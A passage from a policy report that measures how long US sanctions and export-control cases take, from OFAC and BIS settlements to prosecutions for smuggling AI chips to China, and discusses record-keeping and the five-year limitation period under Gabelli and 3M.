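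A similar question arises in the case of the individual with business in Iran, which has the longest lag from the last violation among the 2026 cases, at 5.2 years. Mr. Sanctions' *September 10, 2026* (2026) traces that person's ties to an Iranian software company back to 1987, but OFAC counted violations only from June 2019. Interactive Brokers' first counted violation fell nine years to the day before its settlement, which could be a coincidence or could mean that the parties agreed on a cut-off date. In all three cases, it is safest to read the "first violation" as the first one OFAC penalised.

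### OFAC's own pace

Some of the lag arises within the government. OFAC announced two actions in January 2025 and then none until mid-June, when it penalised GVA. Sidley thinks the pause was likely due to the new administration settling its enforcement priorities. OFAC had also reorganised in early 2023, moving investigations of banks and insurers into its Enforcement Division. Morrison Foerster suggests that this may partly explain why OFAC published fewer cases in 2024. Delays like these can add months to a case, but they don't account for the four years or so that typically pass after the last violation.

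OFAC can move much faster. SkyGeek, a New York supplier of aircraft parts, sent four shipments and attempted two refunds to sanctioned companies in early 2024, and settled by the end of the year. Morrison Foerster takes the speed as a sign of how seriously OFAC regarded its Russia sanctions. The case was also very simple. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* notice (2024) lists only six violations, some of which SkyGeek had disclosed, and a settlement of $22,172.

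Adani's case took only 2.5 years from the first violation to settlement, though it was neither small nor simple. According to OFAC (2026), the company bought Iranian gas from a Dubai trader whose papers listed other origins, and American banks processed $192 million of its payments. Third parties had warned Adani about the trader's cargoes by February 2024, and a bank had stopped one of the payments, but Adani accepted the paperwork. After public reports in June 2025 alleged that it was importing Iranian gas, it suspended all imports of the gas and hired American lawyers to investigate. It gave OFAC large volumes of documents and, 11 months after the reports, settled for $275 million. Even a three-year retention period would have preserved the oldest shipping papers, which were then about two and a half years old.

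## How long Commerce Department export-control cases have taken

In seven settlements over semiconductors, chip-making tools and computing that BIS announced between April 2023 and June 2026, the median enforcement lag was 4.9 years from the first violation and 2.0 years from the last. The OFAC medians are about two years longer, at 7.2 and 3.8 years, but BIS was no faster than OFAC when the violations began in 2020 or later.

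### The sample

The sample is a third the size of the OFAC sample and covers only technology cases, so it may not represent BIS's work as a whole. It leaves out criminal smuggling of AI servers. It also leaves out Solventum, a health-care company, because Kharon gives a date for its settlement (March 2026) but not for its violations.

The dates for Exyte, Applied Materials, Coastal and Bosch come from BIS documents and professional firms' summaries. The dates for Seagate, GlobalFoundries and Cadence, and the subpoena dates below for Cadence and Applied Materials, are widely reported but have not been checked against the original orders and filings. As before, a date given only as a month counts as the middle of that month.

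| Case | First violation | Last violation | Announced | Years from first | Years from last | Self-disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | 17 Aug 2020 | 29 Sep 2021 | 19 Apr 2023 | 2.7 | 1.6 | No |
| GlobalFoundries | Feb 2021 | Oct 2022 | 1 Nov 2024 | 3.7 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Cadence | Feb 2015 | Apr 2021 | 28 Jul 2025 | 10.4 | 4.3 | No |
| Exyte | 8 Mar 2021 | 24 Mar 2022 | 7 Jan 2026 | 4.8 | 3.8 | Yes |
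| Applied Materials | 8 Nov 2020 | 18 Jul 2022 | 11 Feb 2026 | 5.3 | 3.6 | Not stated |
| Coastal PVA | May 2021 | May 2024 | 14 Apr 2026 | 4.9 | 1.9 | No |
| Bosch | 16 Sep 2020 | 26 Sep 2024 | 16 Jun 2026 | 5.7 | 1.7 | Yes |

| Enforcement lag in years | Shortest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, from first violation | 2.7 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
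| OFAC, from first violation | 1.0 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 10.9 |
| BIS, from last violation | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| OFAC, from last violation | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 9.3 |

Without Seagate, GlobalFoundries and Cadence, the BIS medians are 5.1 years from the first violation and 2.7 from the last.

In all seven cases, the first violation came within about five months of the restriction that made it illegal. Several companies were already supplying the customer and continued after BIS changed the rules. The lag from the first violation is therefore close to the age of the restriction.

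### Sales to Huawei

On 17 August 2020, BIS began requiring a licence to sell the Chinese telecoms company Huawei many foreign-made products if they were made with equipment built using American technology. Seagate, which makes hard drives, continued to supply Huawei after its two main rivals stopped. BIS counted 429 violations, the first on the day the rule took effect, involving drives worth about $1.1 billion. Seagate settled the case for $300 million, 2.7 years after the first violation.

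The sales were largely public knowledge. Seagate said publicly in September 2020 that it saw no obstacle to supplying Huawei, and in October 2021 Republican staff on a Senate committee published a report concluding that the company had probably broken the rule. The dispute was over whether the rule covered the drives. To settle that, investigators needed to know which machines Seagate had used to make and test the drives, and who had bought them.

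Bosch, the German engineering group, misread the same rule for four years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) describes 109 violations by two subsidiaries, which sold Huawei about $72 million of sensors and car software. The error began with an email of 25 August 2020, in which a compliance employee in Germany told managers that the sensors were exempt if they contained less than 25% American content and avoided certain listed items. The employee had confused an older rule with the new one, which depended on how Bosch made the sensors, regardless of what they contained.

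Other companies tried to warn Bosch. In September 2020, a contractor that assembled and tested chips wrote that Bosch should assume the rule covered anything the contractor had worked on. In February 2021, the maker of some of Bosch's production machines asked for a written assurance about Huawei, and a Bosch plant signed it, relying on the mistaken email. In June 2023, a prospective supplier explained the rule again and described Seagate's penalty, but Bosch kept selling to Huawei for another 15 months.

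According to Crowell & Moring, BIS credited Bosch with halting the sales as soon as it identified the problem and with promptly reporting itself. If Bosch discovered the violations at the time of the last sale, discovery took four years, and the settlement followed 1.7 years later. As with Nasdaq, one could argue for an earlier date, because Bosch had the necessary information in its files from the start.

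The August 2020 email was sent three weeks before the first violation and was almost six years old when Bosch settled. The Department of Justice (2026) declined to prosecute and gave Bosch credit for preserving, collecting and disclosing relevant documents. If Bosch had lost its files, the companies that sent the warnings might still have had copies, but only Bosch could have shown why its managers ignored the warnings.

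### GlobalFoundries

GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, sent 74 shipments of wafers, worth about $17 million, to SJ Semiconductor without a licence. SJ was an affiliate of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and BIS had put both on the Entity List in December 2020. GlobalFoundries' customer was another company, which had hired SJ to process the wafers. Because of a data-entry error, GlobalFoundries' system did not list SJ as a party to the transactions, so its screening did not flag the shipments.

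GlobalFoundries found the shipments itself and reported them. It paid $500,000 in November 2024, when the oldest shipment was 3.7 years old. The key records showed where the wafers went. An AI chip can also pass through companies that never buy it, such as a server assembler or a warehouse, and a record that names only the buyer would omit them.

### Cadence and the ten-year-old sales

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that makes software and hardware for designing chips, supplied China's National University of Defense Technology through a customer whose name was an alias for the university. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015. Cadence pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that ran from February 2015 to April 2021. The table uses those dates, though the exports that BIS penalised may have started some months later.

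Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, puts Cadence's combined criminal and civil resolution at $140 million. The BIS penalty was $95 million, according to SME Times. Carlson explains that the BIS settlement relied on what Cadence had "reason to know", including what it was aware was highly probable, as well as what it actually knew. Invoices and licence keys can show that Cadence supplied a customer, but investigators need emails, notes and contracts to show what its staff had reason to know about that customer.

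In one such email, from May 2015, Cadence staff were told to use the alias in English and to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters. BIS subpoenaed the company's records in February 2021, when the email was nearly six years old. If Cadence had deleted emails after five years, this one could have been gone by then. Investigators took more than four more years to reach a settlement, but Cadence had a duty to preserve the evidence during that time.

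### Sales to SMIC

Three of the 2026 cases concern SMIC directly. In one, a Chinese subsidiary of Exyte, a German company that designs and builds chip factories, arranged for suppliers in China to deliver flowmeters, pressure sensors and other equipment to SMIC's Beijing plant. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* lists 13 violations involving about 884 items worth $2.85 million. The subsidiary knew who would use the equipment but did not realise that US law covered deliveries from one Chinese company to another.

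Exyte discovered the transfers, reported them to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and hired lawyers to investigate. The order gives no date for the discovery or the disclosure, but it lists the date, quantity and value of every delivery, including two flowmeters worth $993.02. Those details presumably came from the files of Exyte's subsidiary or its suppliers, since American export declarations could not have supplied them for equipment already in China. The oldest delivery was 4.8 years old when the Bureau's *BIS Imposes Administrative Penalty on Exyte Management GmbH* (2026) announced a $1.5 million fine.

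Coastal PVA Technology, a small Californian company, sold chip-manufacturing brushes to SMIC. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) reports 18 violations over three years, involving about $400,000 in sales. Kharon recounts that after BIS sent an inquiry, a senior executive said Coastal had not known the sales needed a licence, so the government discovered the violations before the company did. Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that BIS suspended the $1.7 million penalty for a year because Coastal had shown it had little ability to pay.

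Applied Materials, one of the world's largest chip-equipment makers, had far more compliance staff and experience, and had sold to SMIC since 2000. The dispute concerned ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, BIS told the company on 25 September 2020 that it needed a licence to send such equipment to SMIC. Applied applied for licences, but it also began building the machines partly in Massachusetts and finishing them in South Korea.

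The company's compliance staff believed that the work in Korea made the machines Korean. They relied on "substantial transformation", a customs-law test that does not appear in the export regulations. BIS concluded that the machines were still American, since production had started in Massachusetts and nearly all the parts had come from there. BIS counted 54 shipments from Korea to SMIC, beginning on 23 March 2021, and two attempted shipments, in November 2020 and July 2022.

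The evidence includes internal emails about the Korean plan, some written before the first violation. BIS also found that Applied's export-compliance software had automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and that staff had overridden the block whenever a shipment passed their checklist. A data centre's records could contain similar evidence if its software flags a restricted customer and somebody approves the account anyway. That evidence would survive only if the operator kept records of the overrides as well as the final customer list.

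How BIS discovered Applied's shipments is not public. The case number ends in "21", which may mean that BIS opened the file in 2021, while the shipments were still going out. Federal prosecutors subpoenaed the company in August 2022, within weeks of the last attempted shipment. The earliest violation was then about 1.8 years old, so a two-year retention period would have preserved records of it. It would not have preserved records of the company's first discussions of the Korean plan in spring 2020. The case lasted another three and a half years after the subpoena.

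Applied settled 4.9 years after its oldest completed shipment and 5.3 years after its first attempted one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) fined the company $252 million, the legal maximum. BIS could calculate that figure because it had a value for each of the 56 machines, although the values for the two attempts were estimates.

### Whether BIS is faster than OFAC

Many of OFAC's cases concern decades-old sanctions, whereas six of the seven BIS cases concern restrictions that date from 2020. Those six could not have had a seven-year lag by June 2026. A fairer comparison uses only the cases in each sample whose violations began in 2020 or later.

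| Violations that began in 2020 or later | Cases | Median years from first | Median years from last | Median length of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | 6 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| OFAC | 7 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

In this comparison, the lag from the last violation is the same at BIS and OFAC, and the lag from the first violation is longer at BIS. This does not show that OFAC is faster, because its seven cases began between 2021 and 2024, which left less time for long lags. Cadence, the one BIS case about an older restriction, took 10.4 years, longer than any OFAC case except Nasdaq's.

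Haas and Unicat, both in the OFAC sample, settled with BIS and OFAC at the same time. When the agencies coordinate like this, neither agency can be called quicker.

The shorter length of BIS violations explains little of the original gap. Across the full samples, the median violation lasted 1.7 years in BIS cases and 2.1 years in OFAC cases, a difference of about five months. Among the newer cases, BIS violations lasted longer than OFAC violations.

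Self-disclosure doesn't explain the gap either. Three of the seven BIS cases began with a self-disclosure, compared with six of 21 at OFAC. The three BIS cases had a median lag of 4.8 years from the first violation and 2.0 from the last, while the other four had medians of 5.1 and 2.7. The self-disclosed cases had shorter lags, as expected, but one more case could reverse that. OFAC's self-disclosed cases were no faster than its others.

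The five-year time limit on most export-control cases is more likely to have influenced BIS's timing. BIS penalized Exyte 60 days before the company's oldest delivery was five years old. Applied settled 40 days before its oldest completed shipment reached that age, and Coastal settled between 17 and 47 days before its first sale did. The fact that three separate SMIC cases ended this close to the limit suggests that BIS was working to a deadline.

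Alternatively, BIS may have left out older sales because the limit had already passed, which would make any case appear to end just in time. That could have happened with Coastal, whose first counted sale came about five months after BIS added SMIC to the Entity List. It is a weaker explanation for Exyte, whose first counted delivery came only 80 days after the listing, and for Applied, whose order describes in detail when the shipments from Korea began.

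BIS also penalised Applied's November 2020 attempt and Bosch's earliest sales after the five-year limit had passed. Applied waived the limit as a defence in its settlement, and Bosch may have done the same. Alvarez & Marsal (2026) report that BIS wants Congress to double the limit to ten years. If investigators have been treating the limit as a deadline, a longer one could give them time for harder cases but also let easy ones take longer.

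### BIS's money, staff and outreach

Tom's Hardware reports that a 2024 Senate inquiry found BIS underfunded and reliant on companies' voluntary compliance. The government has since proposed a 123% increase in the agency's budget for 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026). More investigators could shorten both the time between a tip and a subpoena, which matters most for preserving records, and the years of work that follow.

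The sample does not yet show any such effect. The four 2026 cases took between 4.8 and 5.7 years from the first violation, longer than Seagate in 2023 or GlobalFoundries in 2024. But all six cases concern restrictions from 2020, so the later settlements have longer lags, and the difference is not evidence that BIS has slowed down. BIS may also have done most of its investigating in the 2026 cases before any new money arrived.

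Penalties have grown much faster than the number of large cases. Torres Trade Law reports that BIS imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, has said that the 2026 total was already double 2025's. A single case, such as Applied's at $252 million, can account for much of a year's total, so these figures measure how severe BIS has become and are of very little use for judging its speed.

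Penalties are rising, but BIS is doing less to help companies understand the rules. CSIS finds that government-led training and outreach have slowed, and *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. This could lengthen the discovery lag. Exyte and Coastal both knew who their customer was but didn't know the rule. Bosch had essentially two people working on export controls in the United States for most of the four years it was violating them, and has since added 66 compliance staff.

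Less outreach could be especially harmful to data-centre operators, because BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access can apply to customers they already serve. An operator that misunderstands the rule could be in violation from the first day, as Seagate was, and, like Bosch, not realise it for years. The evidence would include usage logs from the rule's first weeks, which would by then be several years old.

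## How quickly AI chip smuggling has been charged

By December 2026, US prosecutors had announced at least six cases over the smuggling of AI chips or servers to China. The median enforcement lag was 2.5 years from the start of the alleged scheme and 0.8 years from the last dated act. Both medians are at most about half the BIS ones, but the comparison makes prosecutors look faster than they are, because their lag ends when a criminal case opens, while the BIS lag ends when a civil case is settled.

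Controls on AI chips began in October 2022, so no chip case could have had a lag of more than about 4.2 years by December 2026, and slower cases may not have come to light yet. The maximum lag is shorter for newer chips. Nvidia began shipping its H200 in 2024, so a case about it could hardly have taken more than two and a half years.

### The six prosecutions

The list may well be complete for cases since January 2025. In their November 2026 statement on Megaspeed, the Departments of Commerce and Justice counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the current administration, without naming them. The six cases below also had 17 defendants at that date, counting a Houston company that pleaded guilty alongside its owner.

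The "last dated act" is the latest shipment, order or payment for which prosecutors give a date. As before, a date given only as a month or year is treated as the middle of that period.

| Case | Scheme allegedly began | Last dated act | Charges public | Years from first | Years from last | Alleged value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions (Los Angeles) | Oct 2022 | Jul 2025 | 5 Aug 2025 | 2.8 | 0.1 | Tens of millions of dollars |
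| Janford Realtor (Tampa) | Sep 2023 | Jan 2025 | 19 Nov 2025 | 2.2 | 0.8 | $3.9 million in payments |
| Operation Gatekeeper (Houston) | Oct 2024 | May 2025 | 8 Dec 2025 | 1.1 | 0.6 | $160 million |
| Super Micro associates (New York) | 2024 | May 2025 | 19 Mar 2026 | 1.7 | 0.8 | $2.5 billion |
| Zheng, Kelly and English (Georgia) | May 2023 | Apr 2024 | 25 Mar 2026 | 2.9 | 1.9 | $170 million, never shipped |
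| Earthmade Computer (Los Angeles) | 2023 | Oct 2024 | 1 Oct 2026 | 3.2 | 2.0 | $300 million |

The Tampa and Georgia lags are counted from the start of the alleged conspiracies, months before any goods moved. The first Tampa export was in October 2024 at the earliest, and the Georgia defendants placed their first order in October 2023. Counting from those dates instead lowers the median lag from 2.5 to 2.1 years. The New York and Earthmade lags could each be half a year longer or shorter, because prosecutors give only the year the conduct began, but this does not change the median.

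Most of the claims below are allegations, but Alan Hsu and his company in Houston have pleaded guilty, as has Willy Sun in New York. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that five prosecutions have produced guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, but it links only Sun's plea to a particular case. Courts may therefore have settled some of the other allegations.

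Prosecutors rarely reveal what first made them suspicious, so the time from violation to discovery is mostly unknown. The table gives the closest available approximation for each case.

| Case | What is public about how investigators learned of it |
|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | No starting point given; export records and payments did not match |
| Janford Realtor | No starting point given; agents stopped the last two of four exports |
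| Operation Gatekeeper | No starting point given; agents detained goods before the arrests |
| Super Micro associates | Commerce's own monitoring led to an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024; the start of the wider case is not public |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | No starting point given; the seller and the chipmaker doubted the buyer in early 2024 |
| Earthmade Computer | No starting point given; a co-conspirator told a Malaysian official that servers had gone to China |

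### ALX Solutions

ALX Solutions, a small exporter in El Monte, California, was founded shortly after the licence requirement was introduced. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* alleges that its operators, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, exported chips to China without licences from October 2022 to July 2025. The BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China* reports that the shipments included Nvidia's H100.

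Export records showed at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but investigators found that those companies had never paid ALX. The money came from Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. Agents then searched the office and seized both defendants' phones, which contained messages about sending controlled chips through Malaysia. Prosecutors announced the charges about a week later.

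The government receives export declarations when goods ship, and prosecutors brought charges a year and a half after the $1 million payment. Much of the 2.8-year lag may therefore have passed before anyone compared the declarations with the payments, although investigators could also have noticed the mismatch early and spent the time building a case. Either way, keeping records longer would not have helped.

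### Operation Gatekeeper

The Houston case has the shortest lag from the start of the scheme and the most admitted facts. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling on 10 October 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme.

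Much less than $160 million of hardware reached China. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of chips did, according to Covering Katy, a Texas news site, which also reports that Hsu paid a North Carolina supplier $53 million.

Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who had not admitted anything when the case became public. Gong's workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand in US warehouses, and the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped organise inspections of the relabelled chips and discussed a false story that might persuade the authorities to release detained goods.

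The court papers stayed sealed until after agents arrested Yuan on 28 November and Gong on 3 December. Click2Houston (2025) covered the announcement on 8 December, 59 days after Hsu's plea. The lag from the first export is 1.0 years if measured to the plea and 1.1 years if measured to the announcement. Sealing made little difference here, but some chip cases already under way may still be sealed and unknown to the public.

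### Super Micro and Megaspeed

The New York case, by far the largest, concerns servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company that prosecutors have not charged. The first indictment, unsealed on 19 March 2026, charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, who ran the Taiwan office; and Sun, an outside broker (Fortune, 2026).

Prosecutors allege that the three men directed a Southeast Asian company ("Company-1") to order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, servers travelled from the United States through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. About $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

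Company-1's paperwork named it as the end user. Super Micro's compliance staff checked in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes, but prosecutors allege that the staff saw non-working replicas. The defendants then allegedly moved serial-number labels onto some of the replicas and reused them for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations on 18 December, and charges followed three months later.

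A second indictment, which the Department of Justice announced on 8 December 2026 in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), adds a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, and describes the role of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. Shao allegedly financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, writes that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling.

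Super Micro says it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025 (*US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology*, The Straits Times, 2026). A block on one customer's name can be easy to get round. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports an allegation that Liaw thanked Shao in April 2025 for "bringing big business", then told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and send them to Megaspeed.

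Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful. Singapore's police found no offence by its former chief executive, though investigations continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang and Shao are at large. Press reports differ on the date of Sun's plea agreement, placing it from September to November 2026. His plea does not prove the charges against the others.

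Megaspeed is the only company here for which the government has said when its inquiry began. Commerce opened the inquiry in 2024, between 1.9 and 2.9 years before the indictment that describes the company's role, so most of the lag before charges probably came after the government became suspicious. The alleged Japanese purchase took place while the inquiry was open, so earlier discovery does not necessarily stop a scheme.

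Commerce requested some records soon after they were created. It asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, when any from 2024 were at most 17 months old. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month.

### Earthmade Computer

Greg Lui owned Earthmade Computer, a hardware reseller near Los Angeles. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026, two days after a grand jury indicted him. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges of conspiracy, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money.

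*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes allegations that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought restricted servers, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore with papers naming acceptable buyers, and then re-exported them to China. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. As in the evidence against ALX, the money didn't come from a plausible user of the servers.

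Lui allegedly paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers in one order and had them sent to Malaysia. An alleged accomplice later told an official there that a buyer in China had received them. The date of that conversation is not public, so it is unclear how long the scheme stayed hidden. If they spoke in 2024, the authorities had a strong lead two years before the arrest and spent most of the lag investigating. The scheme may have stayed hidden for most of that time if the conversation took place in 2026.

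Earthmade has the longest lag of the six on either measure. The earliest conduct took place between 2.8 and 3.7 years before Lui's arrest, so the first invoices might have been gone by then if records were kept for only three years. Investigators presumably demanded records before the arrest, but nobody outside the case knows when.

### Orders that failed

In the Georgia case, no servers reached China. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that three men began conspiring in May 2023 and, that October, used a Thai buyer's name to order 750 servers from a California company for about $170 million. One of them signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China.

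The seller grew suspicious in January 2024, when it noticed that someone copied on emails about its compliance review ran a company based in China and that nobody from the Thai company was included. The next month, the chipmaker tried to verify the Thai end user and failed. The sale fell through, as did a second order for 500 servers in April.

The companies began to doubt the buyer about three months after the order, but charges came more than two years after that. It is not public whether either company told the government in 2024. If neither did, the only evidence of the scheme for some of that time was in the companies' files and the defendants' phones. Prosecutors now quote a text in which one defendant assured another that "no one can hold it as evidence".

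Agents in the Tampa case caught part of the scheme in progress. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that four people used Janford Realtor, a company that never dealt in property, to buy chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two exports totaling 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips went through between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more, which involved ten supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 separate H200 chips.

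### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

The largest known diversion of AI chips came to light in October 2024, when news broke that TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, had found a die (the piece of silicon that does the computing) made by TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, had said that it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. TSMC alerted the Commerce Department and cut off Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei, and BIS added it to the Entity List in January 2025. These facts are widely reported but have not been checked against the original documents.

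Nobody appears to have published the production date of the die TechInsights examined. Chinese customers were already ordering the 910B in 2023, so one to two years from manufacture to discovery is a reasonable guess. Outside researchers estimate that TSMC made at least two million of these dies, and they apparently went unnoticed until someone opened a finished product.

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The BIS cases above, which run to June 2026, include no settlement with TSMC. If the inquiry is still open, it has lasted over two years since the teardown, at least as long as the dies probably took to be discovered.

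TSMC's files would have shown who ordered the dies, when, and to what design, but TSMC needed evidence of where they went after Sophgo received them. Comparing Sophgo's design with Huawei's known processors might also have raised suspicion before production started.

### Records that exposed the schemes and records that hid them

Sellers and customs officers were expected to read most of the false records, which included end-user certificates, shipping papers, product labels and serial-number stickers. In the New York case, the hardware on display was also allegedly fake.

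The schemes were exposed by records that the defendants did not control or did not expect anyone to see, such as bank transfers, private messages, camera footage and a seller's compliance emails. In four of the six cases, payments were evidence of where the money came from. The private messages survived because the defendants left them on their phones, and no rule about chip records would have required anyone to keep them.

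A false certificate is still worth keeping because it can help show that a defendant acted wilfully. A signed promise that servers will stay in Thailand is strong evidence of this when read beside messages about customers in China, though either would be less persuasive alone.

### Whether location or usage records would have helped

None of the prosecutors' announcements mentions a remote location check or a usage log. Whether such records would have shortened the lags must therefore be inferred, and the answer differs from case to case.

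A location record would probably have helped most in the New York case. The servers behind the $510 million allegation had left for China by mid-May 2025, but the replicas were still being used for an inspection seven months later. A non-working replica cannot respond to a signal from a remote server. If Super Micro or BIS could have queried the real machines, they would have found by the summer that thousands of them were not responding or were in the wrong country. A lack of response is weak evidence on its own, since a server in storage would not respond either, but Company-1 would have had to explain why it had bought so many servers and switched none of them on.

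Earthmade and ALX are the next best candidates for earlier detection. Both allegedly sent goods to Southeast Asia over many months, and a check after the first deliveries could have exposed the pattern while it was still going on. A check could have exposed Earthmade's alleged scheme two years or more sooner if investigators learned of it late, but would have saved very little time if they already knew. For ALX, comparing existing export and payment records might have worked just as well.

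Location checks would have helped less in the Tampa and Houston cases. Nvidia designed the A100 years before anyone proposed such checks for exported chips, and agents seized many of the other chips before a customer could switch them on. The checks would not have helped in the Georgia case, because no chips moved.

Usage logs would have helped less than location records in all six cases. Once a smuggled server is running in China, its operator there controls the logs, has no reason to hand them over, and can ignore an American subpoena. Megaspeed could be the exception, because it is a cloud company. Comparing its logs with the number of servers it had bought could show whether the missing capacity ever ran at its declared sites. When a company rents out chips it actually has, usage logs would be the main evidence of who used them, but none of the six prosecutions rests on that kind of violation.

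## When the time limit for bringing a case starts, stops and is waived

An agency that discovers an old violation may already be too late to punish it. For civil penalties, the U.S. Code's *Time for commencing proceedings* (2021) (section 2462) gives the government five years from "the date when the claim first accrued". For most crimes, the Code's *Offenses not capital* (section 3282) gives prosecutors five years from the offence to obtain an indictment or file an information. The limit for IEEPA violations has been ten years since April 2024, but the limit for ECRA violations is still five, according to *Congress Doubles Statute of Limitations for Many Sanctions Violations* (Braverman and Wong, 2024).

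Both laws limit when a case can start, so an indictment on the last day of the fifth year is in time even if the trial takes place two years later. A criminal complaint does not meet the deadline, because section 3282 mentions only indictments and informations. If a suspected smuggler is arrested on a complaint, prosecutors must still obtain an indictment or file an information before the five years are up.

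The time limit in Section 2462 applies if the offender or the property "is found within the United States" during the five years, so that the government can serve papers. On that wording, a foreign company with no American presence, such as a chip reseller, might not be able to use the limit as a defence.

### Why the clock starts at the violation

A claim could "accrue" either when someone breaks the law or when the government finds out. The Supreme Court chose the first reading in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013, reproduced by FindLaw). The SEC had accused two managers at an investment firm of secretly letting one client profit from a fund's out-of-date prices between 1999 and August 2002. It sued in April 2008, more than five years after the last trade, and argued that the time limit should start when it discovered the fraud or reasonably could have.

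Courts allow this "discovery rule" for fraud victims who sue for their losses, but the Supreme Court unanimously refused to extend it to a government agency seeking a penalty. The justices said that most victims have no reason to look for fraud, while the SEC exists to look for it and can subpoena documents, inspect advisers' books and pay whistleblowers. Penalties also punish rather than compensate, and American courts have insisted since 1805 that the threat of a penalty must end at some point.

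The justices also doubted that a court could work out when "the government" knew something. An agency may have hundreds of employees, several agencies may share responsibility, and officials may refuse to hand over the files that would show when they knew. The discovery dates in the Nasdaq and Bosch cases can be disputed for similar reasons.

BIS has less power than the SEC to obtain evidence held by a reseller in Malaysia, but courts probably would not give it more time for that reason. In *3M Co. v. Browner* (1994), the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar argument from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which said that the violations in question were almost impossible to detect. The court said that section 2462 covers the whole federal government, and that its meaning could not depend on one agency's difficulties. It added that discovering a violation late does not restore faded memories,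 lost witnesses or discarded documents.

Starting in August 1980, the manufacturer 3M unwittingly imported chemicals without the required notices. It reported itself in July 1986, but EPA did not file a complaint until September 1988, so it could not penalise violations from before September 1983. If EPA had filed as soon as 3M came forward, it could have penalised violations going back to July 1981. By waiting, it lost the chance to penalise about two more years of violations that it already knew about.

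If BIS learns of an illegal chip shipment four years after it left, it has one year left to investigate and file charges. Each shipment has its own deadline, so for a company like Coastal, which sold to SMIC over three years, the deadlines would expire one by one.

Despite this rule, courts can sometimes pause the clock if the defendant took further steps to hide the violation, a possibility that *Gabelli* and *3M* both leave open. In *Gabelli*, the SEC had dropped that argument, so the Supreme Court did not rule on it. In *3M*, the D.C. Circuit suggested that EPA might be able to use it in future, since importers now had to certify that they had complied. Chip buyers sign certificates too, and a false one might support the same argument. Showing inspectors replica servers, as prosecutors allege happened in the New York case, would presumably support it more strongly.

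### Unpaid penalties: *Core Laboratories* and *Meyer*

BIS can impose a penalty itself, but if the company refuses to pay, the government has to sue. In the 1980s, two appeals courts disagreed about when the time limit for that lawsuit starts. Both cases involved the Commerce Department's rules against helping foreign countries' boycotts, which were part of the Export Administration Act, an earlier export-control statute.

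| | Core Laboratories | Meyer |
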